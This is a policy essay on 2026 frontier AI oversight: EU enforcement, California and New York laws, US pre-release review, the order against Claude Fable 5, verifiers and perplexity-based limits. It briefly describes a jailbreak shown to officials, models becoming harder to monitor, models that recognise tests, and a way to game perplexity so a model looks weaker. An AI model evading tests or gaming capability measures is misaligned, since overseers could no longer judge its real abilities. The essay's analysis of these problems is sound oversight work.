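In late November the Commission was still gathering information, including about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, describes an open letter from campaigners and researchers who want the Commission to move on to evaluations, fines and removal from the market if necessary. They also point out that the most demanding duties rely on developers' statements about themselves, and want the EU to build the capacity to check those statements.

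The office may not be ready to do much more. Its procedural rules for fines were still a draft in October (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*). Agence Europe reported that 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety before the powers took effect, little more than one person for each company that received a request. The office also depends on developers for news of incidents. Brando Benifei, who steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face breach from a company's blog (quoted in Gao, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

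### California and New York enforce the company's own plan

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers "frontier" models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Its main duties apply to developers with revenue above $500 million a year, who must publish a safety framework and follow it. With each new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risk and say how much outsiders were involved. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or tell the authorities within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

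SB 53 gives company promises some legal force, because California's attorney general can sue a developer for breaking its own framework. But the developer may rewrite the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. In February, Anthropic openly deleted its promise to pause training. The law could not penalise the company for that, though it could have if Anthropic had kept the promise in its framework and ignored it.

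The $1 million penalty is also small. For a developer with sales of $20 billion a year, it is less than half an hour's revenue, while the EU's maximum fine would be $600 million. A lawsuit could still hurt the company's reputation and force it to hand over internal documents.

The law may also miss some important models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations. If California counts operations the same way, its duties for each new frontier model wouldn't apply to them. Bommasani and colleagues had warned in their report for the state's governor that such thresholds are imperfect, and that lawmakers need a way to replace the measure as well as the number.

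New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties and sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting an incident. The legislature's original bill would have banned deploying any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That would have made a bad enough test result a legal reason to stop a release, but the final law dropped the ban.

### Washington's voluntary preview

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It tells the director of the National Security Agency to use classified tests to decide how much hacking ability makes a model a "covered frontier model". Developers may ask whether their model qualifies and may give the government access for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners". That release can come long before the public one, although press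 reports often describe the period as 30 days before public release.

The order says it doesn't authorise any mandatory licence or permit. It also doesn't specify what should happen if the government finds a model dangerous.

Officials finished the detailed framework by the start of August but wouldn't reveal its contents or who had seen it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). It was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called it a "de facto" licensing system. Although the scheme was voluntary, the government had already halted or delayed three models that summer.

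### The order against Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used export control powers to order the company to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic shut down both models for every customer to be sure of complying.

The public evidence for the order comes almost entirely from Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that somebody had shown the government a jailbreak, which essentially meant asking the model to read a particular program's code and fix any flaws. The company reviewed a demonstration that found a few minor, already known flaws. It said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without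 a jailbreak.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but anyone with the same code and instructions could test its claim about other models by giving them to GPT-5.5. If Anthropic was right, the jailbreak gave attackers almost nothing new. Before the launch, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private teams had together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards without finding a "universal" jailbreak that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. The order therefore seems to have given one narrow result more weight than a large body of testing that the government had taken part in.

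A single result can deserve that much weight if it reveals a serious danger that everyone else missed. Nobody can judge whether it does without seeing the evidence, and the government gave Anthropic only a verbal account. Outsiders also couldn't rule out a political motive. According to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, Anthropic had already fallen out with the Defense Department over the use of its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the government had labelled the company a supply-chain risk.

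The government eased the restrictions about three weeks later. RUSI reports that the White House and Anthropic had begun working on a framework for judging how severe a flaw is, which was not in place at the time of the shutdown.

### The delay to GPT-5.6

Also in June, the White House asked OpenAI to postpone GPT-5.6 because of concern about the model's hacking ability, and OpenAI agreed. The White House cleared the launch after technical tests and talks with OpenAI's executives, and OpenAI scheduled it for 9 July, according to Holmberg (2026), in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*.

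In this case, no findings were published. The concern was that models able to find flaws in software could help foreign armies and intelligence services, but the same concern applies to any strong coding model. Officials and OpenAI could examine the test results, but customers and independent researchers could not, so the public can't tell whether the tests led OpenAI to fix something or just reassured the officials.

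OpenAI's consent is also weak evidence that the process was voluntary, because the government had shown that month that it could shut down a rival's product overnight. OpenAI said it didn't want this kind of government access to become the long-term default, because the arrangement kept the best tools from people who need them.

Even with better procedure, a check before release would come too late to prevent harm during internal testing, such as the Hugging Face breach that same July.

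### Verifiers that developers pay for but don't choose

Some lawmakers want independent verification organisations to do the checking. California created an official designation for them in September 2026. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* explains that an organisation can earn it by showing expertise, independence and documented methods, but no developer has to use a designated organisation. Connecticut is setting up a pilot with up to five verifiers, and companies that pass can use the result to support their case in civil lawsuits. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028, and the auditors must be financially independent of the developers. In Congress, the bipartisan FRONTIER AI Act would require checks every six months by verifiers that the Department of Commerce licenses.

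The paper also proposes a fund that would separate the company paying for a check from the people carrying it out, without charging taxpayers. If a developer disputed a finding, the fund's administrator would pick a second verifier and pay it from a reserve. The Gujarat pollution experiment is good evidence for this kind of arrangement, but its readings went to a regulator that could close factories, and a verifier's report needs a similar recipient. Under the paper's plan, a regulator or court would see the full report whenever a company had to fix something, and the verifier would test the system again afterwards.

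Checking models twice a year may be too infrequent. Anthropic launched new top models in June, September and November 2026, about ten weeks apart on average. If releases fall at random between six-monthly checks, a new model goes unchecked for three months on average, and its successor may already be on sale by then. A law could avoid this by requiring a check of each major model and keeping the scheduled checks as a fallback.

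Evaluators and developers' staff often know one another and think about risk in similar ways. This threatens a verifier's independence, as funding does, and the paper warns that it could produce an intellectual "monoculture". Hiring auditors, security specialists and biologists from outside the AI industry might change that where a central fund wouldn't, though these hires would need time to learn how the models work.

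### A duty to answer each finding in public

A less expensive reform would require developers to reply to serious outside findings. The Belfer Center found no qualifying public response to 154 of 179 significant findings over three and a half years. The 179 findings average about four a month across the whole industry, so replying to them all would be a small burden.

US transport law offers a model. When the National Transportation Safety Board makes a recommendation to the Secretary of Transportation, the secretary must reply in writing within 90 days and give reasons for refusing any part of it. The public can read the recommendation and the reply. The board can't force the secretary to act, but somebody has to defend a refusal, particularly if an accident follows.

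Describing a flaw publicly can help attackers, so an AI developer could send the technical details to a regulator in confidence and publish only whether it accepts the finding, what kind of fix it has made and when somebody will retest it. Somebody would also have to screen the findings, because AI makes it easy to produce hundreds of plausible but worthless reports. The Belfer study's criteria for significant risk could serve as a first filter.

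The duty would have little effect on a company willing to publish "we disagree" every time. It would still show which companies did so, and it would solve the Belfer study's main problem, which is that a company that says nothing may have either fixed a flaw or neglected it.

### Amodei's plan to let government block training

In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed much stronger government powers. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* calls for compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, and government authority to block risky training. Amodei also suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Johnson reports that he also considered limits on computing power, but prefers pauses because they reward companies for making their technology safer. A federal AI centre would decide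 when a pause was justified.

Blocking training addresses the gap in the GPT-5.6 review because it applies before a company starts using a dangerous model internally. The waiting period would help outside testers, who have sometimes had only days with a new model. Anthropic is trying its own waiting period, but it lasts only two weeks.

The plan's effect would depend heavily on how much evidence the government needs before it can act. According to the paper on verification organisations, an earlier draft bill that Anthropic offered to Congress allowed action only when an evaluation found an "imminent catastrophic risk" that could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. Tests rarely give that kind of certainty. In August, while Astra was still in development, OpenAI said only that it couldn't rule out critical hacking ability in the model. Under an "imminent" standard, a government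 would probably have had to wait before acting.

A lower standard would produce more false alarms. Suppose officials test 200 models, of which 10 are truly dangerous. Their test catches 90% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones. They would block 9 dangerous models and 19 safe ones, so about two thirds of the blocked models would be harmless. If they then retested the blocked models with an equally good test whose errors were independent of the first test's, about 8 dangerous models and 2 safe ones would stay blocked. This is a reason to let officials impose a short hold at once, but a longer one only after a second test. The second test would also let through about one more dangerous model, which is a serious drawback if the danger is a pandemic.

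David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to *AI leaders beg* (2026) by Axios. Large companies can afford compliance more easily than small ones. A $10 million testing programme would take 0.05% of the revenue of a company with $20 billion in sales and 5% for one with $200 million. Lawmakers can deal with this by exempting smaller developers, as California did for most of its requirements. It is harder to stop a large company from influencing which dangers the law covers. Anthropic's draft bill covered biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but not the more common harms that the verification paper recommends evaluators study.

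The events of June help explain Amodei's proposal. In its protest over Fable 5, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe models through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". A law could require written reasons, evidence that the developer can examine, and a quick appeal. But unless the law also limited the use of export controls, officials could bypass the new process by sending another letter.

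### Limits measured by perplexity

Any rule about a "much stronger" model needs a way to measure strength. On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested perplexity as the measure of strength.

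Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, before each word, assigns a probability to every word that might come next. If it gave the words that actually appeared the probabilities p₁ to p_N, its perplexity is

(1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N))^(1/N).

For example, if the four words of a passage had probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/256 and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words. A stronger model has a lower perplexity. (In practice, models predict pieces of words.)

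The measure is cheap and improves smoothly as models get better. Developers can track it during training, so a limit could take effect before a dangerous model was finished. It also doesn't require testers to find the right prompts to elicit a hidden ability.

Kaplan replied on 4 December, publishing Anthropic's own figures and offering to collaborate. But he objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push developers towards more reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks, can make it a much better programmer or hacker without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so a company could stay within a perplexity limit while its models became more dangerous.

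A developer could game the number directly with a simple change. For example, it could add a step that halves the probability of every real word and gives the remainder to nonsense words that never appear. The measured perplexity would double, making the model look weaker, and the developer could remove the nonsense words whenever it used the model. An inspector with full access would notice, but a simple measure was meant to reduce the need for such deep inspection.

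Perplexity is also a poor measure of how far AI exceeds people. Language models were already better than humans at predicting the next word in 2022, when they were much worse at most other work. Perplexity might serve as one warning sign among several, alongside tests of hacking, biology and AI research. The agreement could be useful even if it used a different measure, because each developer has less reason to rush if it knows the others are waiting. But rivals who agree to hold back their products may need protection from competition law, and somebody would have to check that they complied.

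### Why drug approval is hard to copy

Drug law already puts the burden of proof on the seller. In the US, a company needs permission before it tests a new drug on people. It usually runs three phases of trials and can't sell the drug until the Food and Drug Administration agrees that the evidence shows it is safe and effective for a stated use. The company pays a fee of more than $4 million for a typical new drug application, but the agency picks the reviewers. Advocates of verification organisations want AI developers to fund checks in the same way, without choosing who does them.

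The science of drug testing is much harder to transfer to AI. Bommasani and colleagues note that medicine can rely on randomised trials, whereas AI has no rigorous science of evaluation. A trial can measure whether a drug helps patients recover because the drug is a fixed substance for a particular illness, but a general-purpose model has millions of uses, and its abilities change when somebody gives it new tools. Patients in a trial also resemble later patients, while people who attack a model keep looking for whatever the testers missed. Unlike a drug, a model may also recognise that it is being tested.

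Catastrophic harms are too rare for trials to rule out. If a test finds no failures in *n* independent attempts, the true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/*n*. Showing that a model fails less than once in a million uses would therefore take about three million attempts without a failure, all representative of real use. Drug trials have the same weakness, so regulators rely on monitoring after approval to find rare side effects. Monitoring works when regulators can act on the first few cases before many people are harmed, but it would be too late if the first failure caused a pandemic.

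Approval also takes time. The agency's review of a new drug typically lasts ten months to a year after the trials have finished, several times as long as the gap between Anthropic's recent model releases. Delay has benefits, but it can also harm people, since a model held back might have helped defenders repair their systems or doctors treat patients. If foreign developers kept releasing models, the public might lose that help and still face much the same danger.

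Some parts of drug law would still transfer well. A developer could register its tests, and the results that would stop a release, before testing starts. A regulator could approve a model for vetted users first and the public later, and each approval could cover one version and a stated set of uses. Just as drug companies need permission before human trials, developers could need permission before they give a new model internet access or let it work inside the company. These measures would require a company to make its case before acting, to someone with the power to refuse, but would not require proof that the model is safe.

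### Secret thresholds

No one outside the government can yet get that kind of hearing under the US preview. RUSI contrasts the preview with the EU's published powers, and objects that Washington now judges models "on criteria that no one outside can see". The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) similarly argues that AI's high-stakes outputs shouldn't be accepted entirely on faith in institutions.

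It makes sense to keep the tests themselves secret, because published hacking tests could teach attackers what works, and a developer that knew the questions could train its model to fail them. But when the rule is also secret, developers can't plan for the threshold, and nobody can tell whether officials treat a favoured company more gently than one they are quarrelling with. RUSI adds that "trusted partner" status may be worth money, which gives companies a reason not to complain. Officials have also used the arrangement for purposes the order doesn't mention, such as asking American companies to withhold new models from the UK's testers until Washington had finished.

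The government could keep the questions classified and still publish how many models it assessed, how many crossed the threshold, how long each review took and what the developers had to change. Members of Congress with security clearance could examine the threshold. If the government had published this information for June 2026, outsiders could at least have checked whether Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 faced the same standard.
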